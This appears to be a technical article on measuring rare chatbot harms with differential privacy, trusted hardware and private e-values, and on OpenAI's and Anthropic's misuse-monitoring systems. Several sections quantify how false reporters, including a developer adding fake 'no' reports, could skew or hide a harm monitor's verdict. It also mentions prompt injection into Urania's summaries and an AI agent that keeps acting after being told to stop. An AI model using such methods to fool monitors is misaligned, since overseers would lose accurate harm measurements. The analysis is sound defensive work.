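| Privacy | Estimate if false reporters send "yes" | Estimate if they send "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| ε = 4 | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| ε = 2 | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| ε = 1 | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.35% | −0.05% |
| ε = 0.1 | 1.15% | −0.85% |

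Stronger privacy makes both attacks more powerful, but it changes the "no" attack most. Without randomization, a few extra "no" answers hardly matter, because nearly everyone answers "no". At ε = 1, the analyst expects 27% of phones to send "yes" by chance, so attackers who always send "no" make flags look rarer than they are.

Collecting more reports doesn't reduce the error caused by fake reporters. Suppose each reporter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a fake who always sends "yes". At ε = 1 and a true flag rate of 0.1%, each report is then as likely to be "yes" as an honest report at a flag rate of 0.26%. The reports have the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two, however many the company collects.

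### Why another local method would not help

The theorem of Cheu and colleagues covers every ε-locally private method for estimating a yes-or-no rate from one round of messages. It requires at least 931 reporters, of whom at most an eighth are false. Converted from their scale of −1 to +1 into a flag rate, the unavoidable error is

A = (1/(2r)) × (m/(2n) + √(ln 6/(2n)))

Every such method gives an estimate that is wrong by A or more, with probability at least 1/78, in at least one of two cases. The first is at some flag rate without an attack, and the second is under some attack when the true rate is 50%. With one false reporter in a thousand and ε = 1, A is 0.16 percentage points for a million reports, and it never falls below 0.054 points, however many reports arrive.

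The proof has three steps:

1. Anyone can turn a randomized response report into the message that another ε-private method would have sent, by processing it further. An attack on randomized response therefore works against the other method too.
2. The attacker picks m reporters at random and has them all send "yes". At a true flag rate of 50%, honest reports are fair coin tosses, so the total is m plus the heads from n − m tosses. Without an attack, a flag rate of 50% plus 2A gives totals that average less than two standard deviations higher. The two situations overlap so much that any set of outcomes has at most 51 times its probability under attack, plus one-third, in the situation without one.
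3. Suppose the method is wrong by A or more under attack with probability below 1/78. Then without an attack, at the higher flag rate, it gives an answer at least A away from 50% with probability below 51/78 + 1/3, which is 77/78. Any answer within A of the higher rate is at least that far from 50%, so the method must be wrong by A or more with probability above 1/78.

Cheu and colleagues also prove that the error of ordinary randomized response is at most a constant multiple of this minimum. A developer can therefore gain little resistance to false reports by randomizing yes-or-no flags differently, and has to limit the number of false reporters or what they can send.

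### When reports name a type of harm

A phone could instead report one of d categories, such as "self-harm", "bad medical advice" or "nothing harmful". If d is large enough and ε is below 1, m false reporters can shift the apparent distribution by an amount of order m√d/(εn), summed over all categories. The shift in the general theorem is smaller by a factor of √(ln n), but Cheu and colleagues remove this factor for a large class of natural methods. People who merely lied about their category could shift the distribution by about m/n.

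In this attack, the false reporters make a randomly chosen half of the d categories look more common. A report that is ε-private about the exact category reveals much less about which half that category is in, with an effective ε of roughly ε/√d. The yes-or-no attack then works as if the privacy parameter were that small. With sixteen categories, the total distortion can be about four times as large as with a yes-or-no question.

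The choice of method matters more when reports cover several categories. The simplest extension of randomized response sends one randomized bit for each category, which lets false reporters cause a total error of order md/(εn). HST reduces this to the best possible order. It publishes a random list for each phone that marks every category with a plus or a minus. The phone looks up the sign of its own category, applies randomized response to it, and sends the result. A false reporter can only reverse one sign and doesn't choose the list, so false reports don't all shift the counts in the same direction. With HST, the error in any single category stays at order m/(εn), so a campaigner who wants one type of harm to look common gains little from the extra categories.

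If the company asks each person about only one type of harm, it should assign the questions at random. If false reporters could choose among ten questions, they could all answer the same one and distort that harm's estimated rate ten times as much as they could under random assignment.

Some defenses look for suspicious patterns in category reports after they arrive, though a report that is a single yes or no has no internal pattern to check. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, discard RAPPOR reports that are too strongly correlated with one another, because independent phones would rarely produce them. This limits the damage without any change to the phones. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025), by contrast, rescaling the estimated frequencies failed to stop attacks on the ranking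 of the categories, and a search for fake users worked only partly.

### Wider bounds for a known share of false reports

If the company can assume that at most a share γ of its reports is false, it can repair the confidence sequence by moving each bound outward by

γ(1 + r)/(2r)

To keep this below 0.05 percentage points at ε = 1, γ must be below about one in 3,000. For a rare harm, false "no" reports have less effect than false "yes" reports, so the upper bound needs to move by only about γ(1 − r)/(2r).

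The company should start from the range for the running average, because false reporters can choose when to send their reports, which breaks the assumption of a constant rate. The limit on γ, the share of reports that are false, must also hold every time the company checks the results. If the company starts a new sequence after an update, 20 false reports among the first 5,000 make up 0.4% of the total, even if their share later becomes negligible.

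Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, constructed what they believe were the first confidence sequences that allow for corrupt data. Their method handles arbitrarily large numbers, so it must limit the influence of extreme values. A yes-or-no report can't be extreme, so the simple correction above is enough. Both methods require the analyst to know an upper limit on the corrupt share, and both produce ranges that stop shrinking at some width.

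The data can't supply that limit. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) studies normally distributed data of which an unknown share, up to 5%, may be corrupt. Even if none is corrupt, the width of a valid interval can shrink only in proportion to 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of observations, compared with 1/√n for an ordinary interval. Halving the width therefore means going from n observations to n⁴ instead of 4n. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) finds the same difficulty when each observation consists of many numbers.

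The problem is worse for yes-or-no reports, because Luo and Gao's interval relies on the known shape of the bell curve and yes-or-no data have no shape beyond the share of "yes" answers. An interval that allows for one false report in 3,000 must therefore keep its full extra width even if every reporter is honest. The company has to choose γ, the share of false reports to allow for, from outside evidence, such as how many accounts an attacker could plausibly control.

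Some flag rates then never lead to a verdict, however many reports arrive. With a limit of 0.15%, ε = 1 and γ = 1/3,000, the monitor can raise an alarm only if the estimate settles above about 0.20%, and can clear the model only if the estimate settles below about 0.13%.

### Lying to the phone and bypassing it

Everything above assumes that false reporters control what their phones send. A person who only taps the wrong answer has less power, because the phone still randomizes that answer. *Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) calls this "input tampering" and uses "randomizer tampering" for attacks that replace the randomization, for instance by hacking the app.

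At ε = 1, if one user in a thousand always taps "yes", the estimated harm rate rises on average from 0.1% to 0.2%, or to 0.26% if those users bypass the randomization and send "yes" directly. Always tapping "no" has almost no effect, because it removes only the "yes" answers those users would otherwise have given. Sending "no" directly lowers the estimate nearly 600 times as much.

Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, derive the best possible accuracy when false data enter before the lottery. In the estimation problems they study, the total error is of the same order as the larger of the error from privacy and the error from false data. Unlike in the setting of Cheu and colleagues, stronger privacy does not increase the error from false data. Li and colleagues also prove that if a fraction γ of users may lie, no test can reliably distinguish two rates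 that differ by γ/(1 − γ) or less. For example, if one user in a thousand may lie, no number of reports can reliably distinguish a flag rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, even if every phone runs the lottery correctly.

A developer therefore needs defenses against both kinds of attack:

| Defense | Against false taps | Against reports that bypass the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Make extra accounts costly | Make extra accounts costly |
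| Random invitation | Limits attackers' share | Limits it if every report needs an invitation |
| Verifiable randomization | No effect | Can prevent them |
| Comparing groups with different r | No effect | Can reveal them |
| Comparing old and new accounts | Can reveal newly created fakes | Can reveal newly created fakes |

When invitations are random, attackers must control a large share of all accounts, not just of those willing to answer. In a service with 800 million users, one in 3,000 is about 270,000 accounts. But the design described earlier invites people in proportion to how many conversations they have, so if each fake account has thirty times as many as the average user, about 9,000 are enough. The company could cap how many conversations count per account, but it would then measure a slightly different rate. A chatbot with 200,000 users is much less protected because 67 accounts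 with average use would reach the same share.

Verifiable randomization requires each phone to attach a cryptographic proof that it randomized the user's answer correctly. A user who can see the random draw before answering can still choose what is sent, by tapping "no" to send "yes" when the draw will reverse the answer. Vεrity prevents this by keeping the draw encrypted, but Bell-Clark and colleagues report that a user's device needs 1,424 seconds to prepare one report and the server needs 1,473 seconds to check it. Checking 6.7 million reports would take more than 300 years of computing time, though many machines could share the work.

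Their faster version, Vεrity-Auth, creates a proof in about 8 milliseconds. It needs a third party who knows the true answer, such as a hospital that has a patient's test result. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2025) also relies on authenticated answers. Nobody can authenticate a user's opinion of a private conversation, but if a classifier in protected hardware sets the flag, the hardware could sign it.

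Sun and colleagues offer a compromise that takes less than half a second per report. The phone first commits to the user's answer and a set of random numbers without revealing them. The server then sends its own random numbers, and the two sets together determine how the answer is randomized. The user can't repeat the randomization to get a different report, but can see the report and withhold it. For some methods with k categories, limiting attackers to withholding reports reduces the error they cause by a factor of order √k.

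The proofs achieve much less for yes-or-no flags. At ε = 1, a "yes" tap produces a "yes" report 73% of the time, and an attacker can withhold the "no" reports. The attacker therefore needs only 37% more accounts to send as many "yes" reports as without the proofs. The company could watch for an unusual number of missing reports, but honest users' phones also lose their connections.

A simpler check is to compare two random groups of phones with different values of r, as suggested earlier. If one reporter in a thousand bypasses the lottery and always sends "yes", the estimate is 0.26% in a group with ε = 1 and 0.20% in a group with ε = 4. Attackers could hide this difference by sending fewer "yes" reports in the first group, but they would then distort the estimate little more than if they had lied to their phones. Detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 27 million reports per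 group, and half the users would have weaker privacy.

Another approach, described in *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026), removes all randomization from users' phones and has an intermediary with trusted processors handle the data. Attackers can then only submit false answers, but users must trust the intermediary's hardware.

### Who would cheat, and what a public limit changes

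A rival company might want to trigger a false alarm. Suppose the true flag rate is 0.1%, the limit is 0.15% and ε is 2. About 5,800 forced "yes" reports among 6.7 million would raise the apparent rate to 0.2%, which is typically enough to trigger an alarm after that many reports.

Campaigners who believe a chatbot is dangerous can ask supporters to tap "yes" whenever the question appears. These supporters may be real customers with verified accounts and unmodified phones, so neither identity checks nor cryptographic proofs would stop them. In a service with 200,000 users, 200 typical users who did this would double a flag rate of 0.1%.

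People suing the developer, or hoping to, would also benefit from a high published rate. The developer could not show that any particular "yes" was false, because the randomization that protects honest users also protects liars. Devoted users might want to keep a chatbot in service, as some people who loved GPT-4o probably would have, but tapping "no" would hide only their own flags.

The developer has a motive to add false "no" reports, and it controls the app and the server. Without randomization, making a flag rate of 0.2% look like 0.1% would require as many invented reports as real ones. With randomization, invented reports need to make up only 0.6% of all reports at ε = 2, and only 0.17% at ε = 1. An outside auditor should therefore issue the invitations, receive the reports directly and check that no invitation produces more than one. *VDDP* (2025) describes a system in which a separate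 verifier checks the servers' calculations. This would stop the developer from miscounting, but it wouldn't show that real users sent the reports.

Attackers can use the published limit to work out how far they have to move the estimate, and the daily bounds to see whether they are succeeding. Keeping the limit secret would be worse, because the developer could change it after seeing the data. With the widened bounds, the chance of a false verdict is at most 5% even if attackers know the limit, as long as their share stays below γ. The company could also give attackers less feedback by publishing the bounds less often than it computes them.

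The alarm for sudden bursts needs special care because it reacts to few reports. In the earlier hourly example, with a true flag rate of 0.1%, adding about 135 forced "yes" reports to an hour's 6,250 honest ones would typically set it off. Attackers could send that many if the server accepted uninvited reports, but with random invitations they would need to receive about 2% of that hour's invitations.

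What happens after an alarm also affects how much attackers can gain. If the model is withdrawn automatically, attackers who trigger a false alarm succeed at once. If experts first read conversations from users who consent, the experts can check whether the harm is real before anyone withdraws the model. False "no" reports never trigger such a review, so an auditor should also have experts examine some models that the monitor has cleared.

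## Google's and OpenAI's systems for analysing conversations that staff cannot read

Randomizing reports on the phone protects users even from the company that collects them. But measuring a rare harm this way takes millions of reports, and the method magnifies the effect of false ones. The main alternative is to let a machine read the conversations in a system that staff cannot see into, and to release only totals, summaries or alerts. Google has used such a system to study how people use an AI feature on its phones. OpenAI has built a different one to detect misuse by its business customers.

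### How Google counts topics in recordings it cannot open

Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones transcribes and summarizes what people record. Its developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading the transcripts. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced a system for this called Provably Private Insights. It covers some of the transcripts from users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe the technical details in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. The system works in five steps:

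1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy parameters they must use and how many times they may use it.
2. The phone checks the service that manages the encryption keys. This service runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that even the server's operator can't look into. The chip provides a signed statement of which program is running there, known as an attestation. The phone uploads the transcript only if that program and the access policy both appear in a public log.
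3. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that the policy names and that run in attested hardware themselves.
4. Inside this hardware, a small language model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category. It handles one upload at a time, and the software clears its state before the next.
5. The system counts the transcripts in each category, adds random noise and releases only the noisy counts. Google has published a chart of topics produced this way at ε = 1.

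This is central differential privacy, with hardware as the trusted party. The key service records which uploads the system has already used and keeps this record in the same memory as the keys, so an operator who wiped the record to analyze the same transcripts again would also lose the keys.

The noise has to be large enough to hide any single upload, so the system must limit how many categories one upload can count towards. It bases this limit on the 83rd percentile of categories per upload, estimated from a separate part of the data. It adds noise to that estimate too, because an exact percentile could reveal information about one person. In an example from Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, an operator mixes Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 fall into one category and 17 into two. The 83rd smallest number of categories is then Alice's, so an exact percentile would reveal whether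 her recording also belonged in a second, embarrassing category.

The two accounts differ on what ε = 1 protects. Lagzdin and Ramage call it a guarantee for each user, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues say the system currently treats each upload separately. The two agree only if each user uploads once. If someone's phone makes ten uploads, the total ε can reach 10, as with repeated randomized reports. Google plans to let developers set the limit per person and per week instead.

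Google's chart shows topics, not harm, but the same system could count harmful replies. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest asking the model whether a user is frustrated, or having it rate the accuracy of the app's summaries. The access policy lets developers change the model's instructions freely, because the noise protects each upload whatever they ask. Outsiders can therefore verify that no transcript leaked, but not that the model applied the company's announced definition of harm. To rely on a harm rate from this system, an auditor would need the policy to specify the model and its instructions too.

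### How much smaller the error is

Take the earlier example of one million conversations at ε = 1, with a harm rate of 0.1%. The table adds the ordinary sampling error to the comparison of local and central noise:

| Source of error | Percentage points | Conversations, out of 1,000 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Local randomization at ε = 1 | 0.096 | 960 |
| Ordinary sampling, without privacy | 0.003 | 32 |
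| Central noise on one published count at ε = 1 | 0.00014 | 1.4 |

One conversation can change the count by at most one, so the standard noise added to a central count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, regardless of the number of conversations. When each phone randomizes its own report, the error in the count grows with the square root of the number of phones. An estimate from about 2,100 conversations with central noise is as precise as one from a million locally randomized reports. A company would need about 920 million local reports to match the ordinary sampling error of a million conversations.

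This would help small companies most. A company whose chatbot had 200,000 users could not use local randomization to show that it was within a limit of 0.15%. With one conversation from each user and central noise at ε = 1, the standard error would be about 0.007 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for local reports.

Computing power limits how many conversations Google's system can examine. According to Tandon's talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, the production version runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. A batch of that size would still have a sampling error of only 0.01 points. Models with more than 20 billion parameters remain difficult to run on ordinary processors, and Google hopes to use specialized AI chips for them.

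With so little noise, the classifier's mistakes become the main problem. One false alarm per thousand harmless conversations distorts the rate about 700 times as much as the central noise does.

### Shuffling and secure aggregation

A company can get much of this accuracy without analysing the text on any hardware but the user's own. Users or a classifier on their phones still flag conversations, but the company sees only the combined flags.

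In shuffling, each phone sends its report through an intermediary, which removes the sender's identity and mixes the reports before passing them on. With yes-or-no reports, the company learns only how many said "yes". Everyone else's random answers hide each user's flag, so each phone needs to add very little randomness. Among a million phones, only about 70 need to replace their flag with a coin toss. Roughly 35 of them send a random "yes", and the total is typically off by about six. This gives a central ε of 1, apart from a one-in-a-million probability that the guarantee fails.

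Privacy depends on the intermediary mixing the reports before the company sees them. If it doesn't, users are protected only by the randomness each phone adds, with an ε of about 10, which could multiply someone's odds of guessing a user's answer correctly by more than 20,000. The company could also run most of the phones itself and subtract their answers from the total. On the other hand, a false "yes" counts as only about one report, compared with 1.58 under local randomization at ε = 1.

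Secure aggregation uses cryptography to hide individual flags. In one version, each phone splits its flag into two numbers that look random and sends one to each of two servers. To report a "yes", it might send 6,400,000 to the first and 3,600,001 to the second. These add up to 10,000,001, which counts as 1 because the servers ignore multiples of ten million. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the servers then combine only their two sums. Neither server learns any individual flag unless they share more than these sums.

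A company could still work out one real phone's flag from an exact total by mixing that phone with 999 fake ones whose flags it knows. Some systems therefore have each phone add a little noise, so that the total contains about as much noise as under central privacy. A hacked phone could also send numbers that add up to a million instead of one, so the servers need proof that each hidden value is 0 or 1. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, cite poor scalability and vulnerability to fake participants as reasons to use trusted hardware instead. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes another system for collecting statistics from many devices, which relies on Intel's trusted hardware.

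### Clio and Urania, which look for patterns nobody has specified

Staff can count only what they think to look for. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it might not have thought to count sycophantic replies either. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, can find patterns that nobody specified beforehand. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations and releases a single description of each large group. Another model rates the privacy of the results from 1 to 5.

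How well this protects users depends on how well the models follow their instructions. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) object that nobody can state a precise guarantee for such a system, and that its protection might change with the next model. Clio's developers also wrote that formal guarantees were difficult to apply to rich descriptions in text. Liu and colleagues built Urania to provide a formal guarantee.

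Urania also groups similar conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the center of each group and when it measures the group's size. It skips groups that appear too small. In each remaining group, a model labels a sample of conversations with up to five keywords each, chosen from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and passes the most common keywords to another model, which writes the group's description without seeing any conversation. A user who hides instructions to the model in a conversation can therefore influence the description only through a few keywords.

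The total ε is the sum of the values for each step. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because Clio's code is not public, they compared Urania with a simplified imitation that they call Simple-Clio:

| Setting | Total ε, including the keyword list | Groups | Share of Simple-Clio's topics that Urania found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest privacy tested | 17 | about 3,700 | 72% |
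| Strongest privacy tested | 5 | about 300 | 8% |

Without any noise, Urania found 91% of the topics. Most of the loss therefore comes from the privacy protections, and Liu and colleagues attribute much of it to the method for choosing the groups' centers. Language models comparing the two systems' summaries preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But both systems' summaries were poor, averaging below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

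Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report an attack that tried to tell whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the data. It ranked an included conversation above an excluded one 53% of the time for Urania and 58% for Simple-Clio, compared with 50% for guessing. They see this as evidence that Urania offers significantly stronger protection, but a single attack that barely beats guessing on either system is weak evidence. Urania's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it, though only at stricter settings (lower ε). Someone's odds of guessing right can grow by a factor of up to about 150 when ε is 5, and up to about 24 million when ε is 17.

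Urania would probably miss a rare harm at the stricter settings. If it divided a million conversations into 300 groups, the average group would contain about 3,300 conversations, while a harm with a rate of 0.1% would appear in only 1,000. Those 1,000 could easily end up in a larger group about something else. The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than everything a person has written. Liu and colleagues leave the analysis of a continuing stream of conversations to future work. A developer could use Clio or Urania occasionally to find new kinds of harm and count those harms by another method.

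### OpenAI, Anthropic and the dispute over 30 days of records

On August 19, 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that sends OpenAI alerts about individual customers instead of totals. It is for business customers whose prompts and responses OpenAI has promised not to retain. OpenAI's earlier safety checks for these customers examined each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards or an AI agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.

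The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. When automated systems detect a risk, OpenAI receives only the risk's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content. By law, OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it still keeps images flagged as such for staff to review.

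OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a September 30 article by the consulting firm Convective, reports that a phased rollout began on September 22. The article takes its technical details from OpenAI's implementation guide and doesn't mention a white paper. When a classifier or a sampling policy selects an interaction, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, where it must remain for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of these records but no copies.

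Anthropic had taken a different approach in June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required businesses using its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, to let the company keep their conversations for 30 days, even if it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. Approved reviewers could open conversations that Anthropic's automated systems had flagged, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

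Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

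PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic announced a change to its enterprise data retention policy on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems will scan the records and send flags directly to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in the fall. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

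Both companies now accept that detecting some attacks requires stored records, and both plans let customers hold those records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the companies' software still has to decrypt and read the text, even if no employee does. As of early September, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit of its design.

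Neither system measures how often a model harms its users. Both mainly look for misuse by customers or by people who have stolen a customer's credentials, and neither company has announced that it will publish a rate. OpenAI's alerts contain no random noise, and the company uses them to decide whether to act against a customer, so differential privacy doesn't apply. A count of alerts would not give the rate of misuse, because a classifier chooses some of the interactions for their apparent risk. If the sampling policy picks others at random, OpenAI could estimate the rate from those alone. According to Axios, OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer versions of ChatGPT, so it would miss most of the private conversations in which a chatbot might encourage self-harm.

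### Why daily publication needs more than one noisy count

The error of 0.00014 points applies to a count that the company publishes once. If it published the same count every day for a hundred days with fresh noise each time, the total ε would be 100. Anyone could average the results, which would be off by only about 0.14 conversations, and round to the exact count. Someone who also knew every flag but one could then work out the remaining flag.

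A company can track a running total for a year by publishing a separate noisy count each day that covers only that day's conversations. Each conversation then enters only one release, at ε = 1, and anyone can add up the daily counts. After a year, the accumulated noise is typically 27 conversations, which is small next to the ordinary sampling error of about 600 at a million conversations a day. Publishing the running total itself every day would be far less accurate. To keep the total ε at 1, the company could use ε = 1/365 for each release, but each total would be off by about 516 conversations. Even with separate daily counts, a person who talks to the chatbot every day loses privacy every day, so the company would have to sample each person only once or set the limit per person.

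An analyst can construct a confidence sequence from the daily counts if she allows for the added noise. She must not publish a range computed from the exact flags, because its ends would reveal the exact count. Anyone who knows that the monitor was one harmful conversation short of its threshold can also infer from an alarm that the next conversation was harmful.

### Adding noise to a gambler's money

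Trusted hardware could also run the betting test from the earlier sections on the true flags and publish only a noisy version of the gambler's money. The test keeps false alarms rare only because this money, the e-value, averages at most 1 when the hypothesis she bets against is true, and adding ordinary noise breaks that property.

Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 0.15% and the gambler bets that the rate is 0.3%. Each harmful conversation doubles her money, and each harmless one reduces it by 0.15%. Changing one conversation's label therefore changes her money by a factor of about two, and its logarithm by about 0.69. To hide this change at ε = 1, the hardware can add noise Z to the logarithm, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.69. This multiplies her money by e^Z.

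Z averages zero, but e^Z does not average 1. A Z of +1 multiplies the money by 2.72 and a Z of −1 multiplies it by 0.37, which gives an average of 1.54. For Laplace noise with scale b, the average is

1/(1 − b²)

With b = 0.69, this is about 1.93. If the hardware published a new batch's result with this noise each day, and the analyst multiplied the results together, a gambler with no real evidence could hold $730 on average after ten days, so an alarm at $20 would not be meaningful evidence.

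In *Differentially Private E-Values*, Csillag and Mesquita (2025) correct this by shifting the noise downwards so that, on average, it multiplies the money by at most 1. With Laplace noise, this means dividing the money by 1.93 in the example. With bell-curve noise, they subtract half the noise's variance from the logarithm of the money. The bell-curve version satisfies a somewhat weaker form of differential privacy, but its correction always works, whereas the Laplace correction exists only if b is below 1.

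The correction subtracts 0.66 from the logarithm of the gambler's money at each release, no matter how many conversations the release covers. If the true rate is 0.3%, that logarithm grows by about 0.00058 per conversation, so the correction would outweigh the gain from a batch of fewer than about 1,100 conversations. With a single release, she would typically need about 6,300 conversations to reach $20, compared with about 5,200 without privacy and 2.5 million with local randomization at ε = 1.

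Csillag and Mesquita tested their method on a prediction model whose error rate rose partway through a simulated deployment. With bell-curve noise, the private test often raised an alarm at nearly the same time as the ordinary one, even with strong privacy. The method can also produce a confidence interval, but to do so it must test many candidate rates and divide the privacy budget among them.

The method works poorly with large bets. A gambler who bets that the rate has jumped to 3% multiplies her money by 20 after each harmful conversation. Hiding a change that large at ε = 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of about 3, and no correction exists for noise of that scale. *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) solves this by limiting how much any one observation can change the gambler's money and having her leave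 part of it unbet in each round.

They also prove how fast the money can grow under any ε-private method. Let P be the distribution of the data under the hypothesis she bets against and Q the true distribution. The highest possible average growth of the logarithm per observation is the smallest value, over all distributions Q′, of

KL(Q′, P) + ε × TV(Q′, Q)

KL is the growth rate that a gambler could achieve without privacy if the data followed Q′. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q′ and Q give to the same event. For the bet on 0.3%, the minimum at ε = 1 equals the growth rate without privacy, so privacy barely slows growth in the long run. For a jump to 3%, the limit is 44% of the rate without privacy. A private test would then need at least 110 conversations on average to reach $20, compared with about 50 without privacy, which is still very fast.

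For continuous monitoring, Jacobsen and colleagues use batches of increasing length and repeat the last published value between batches, which does not weaken privacy. Apart from a minimum waiting time, this comes within a constant factor of the best possible performance, and the analyst can bring that factor as close to 1 as she likes by accepting a longer wait. In simulations with yes-or-no data and 100 runs per setting, their test consistently stopped earlier than a recent private test designed for such data. They suggest that their ideas could lead to confidence sequences under central privacy but do not construct any.

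### What each method asks people to trust

| Method | What users must trust to keep their data private | What the accuracy of the harm rate depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Local randomization | The software on their phone | Honest reporters who recognize harm |
| Shuffling | The intermediary, and enough other phones that add noise | The same |
| Secure aggregation with noise | Servers that do not collude, and enough other phones that add noise | The same, and proof that each report is valid |
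| Trusted hardware | The chip, its maker and the people who inspect the code | The classifier, its instructions and genuine uploads |

Google's guarantee assumes that the chip's maker doesn't collude with Google. It also doesn't cover side channels, which are clues such as the size of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use. Tandon acknowledges known attacks on current hardware. If one succeeded, the attacker could read whole transcripts. By comparison, someone who stole a database of randomized reports at ε = 1 could improve the odds of guessing a flag by a factor of 2.7 at most. The keys to Google's uploads expire, which should limit how many transcripts an attacker could read at once, but outsiders can't verify that the system enforces the expiry.

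The code is public, but this helps only if someone reads it. A phone checks that a program appears in the log, not that anyone has found it safe, so it could send data to a harmful program before an inspector noticed. Each update also gives inspectors new code to check. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the open challenges for this kind of system, along with appeals and incident handling.

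For a harm as rare as one in a thousand conversations, trusted hardware is much more accurate than local randomization, and it doesn't depend on users to recognize harm or to answer at all. But it requires the sensitive text to leave the phone, so it loses local randomization's strongest feature. Users who would upload recordings of meetings may not be willing to upload conversations about suicide. If only some users agree to upload their conversations, the measured rate applies only to that group.

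An auditor could test the classifier inside the hardware by uploading a separate batch of conversations that experts have already labeled. With 100,000 harmless conversations and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the noisy count would typically give that rate to within 0.007 percentage points. The test conversations would have to resemble real ones. The access policy would also have to fix the classifier's model and instructions, so that the developer couldn't use a more lenient classifier on users' conversations than on the auditor's batch.
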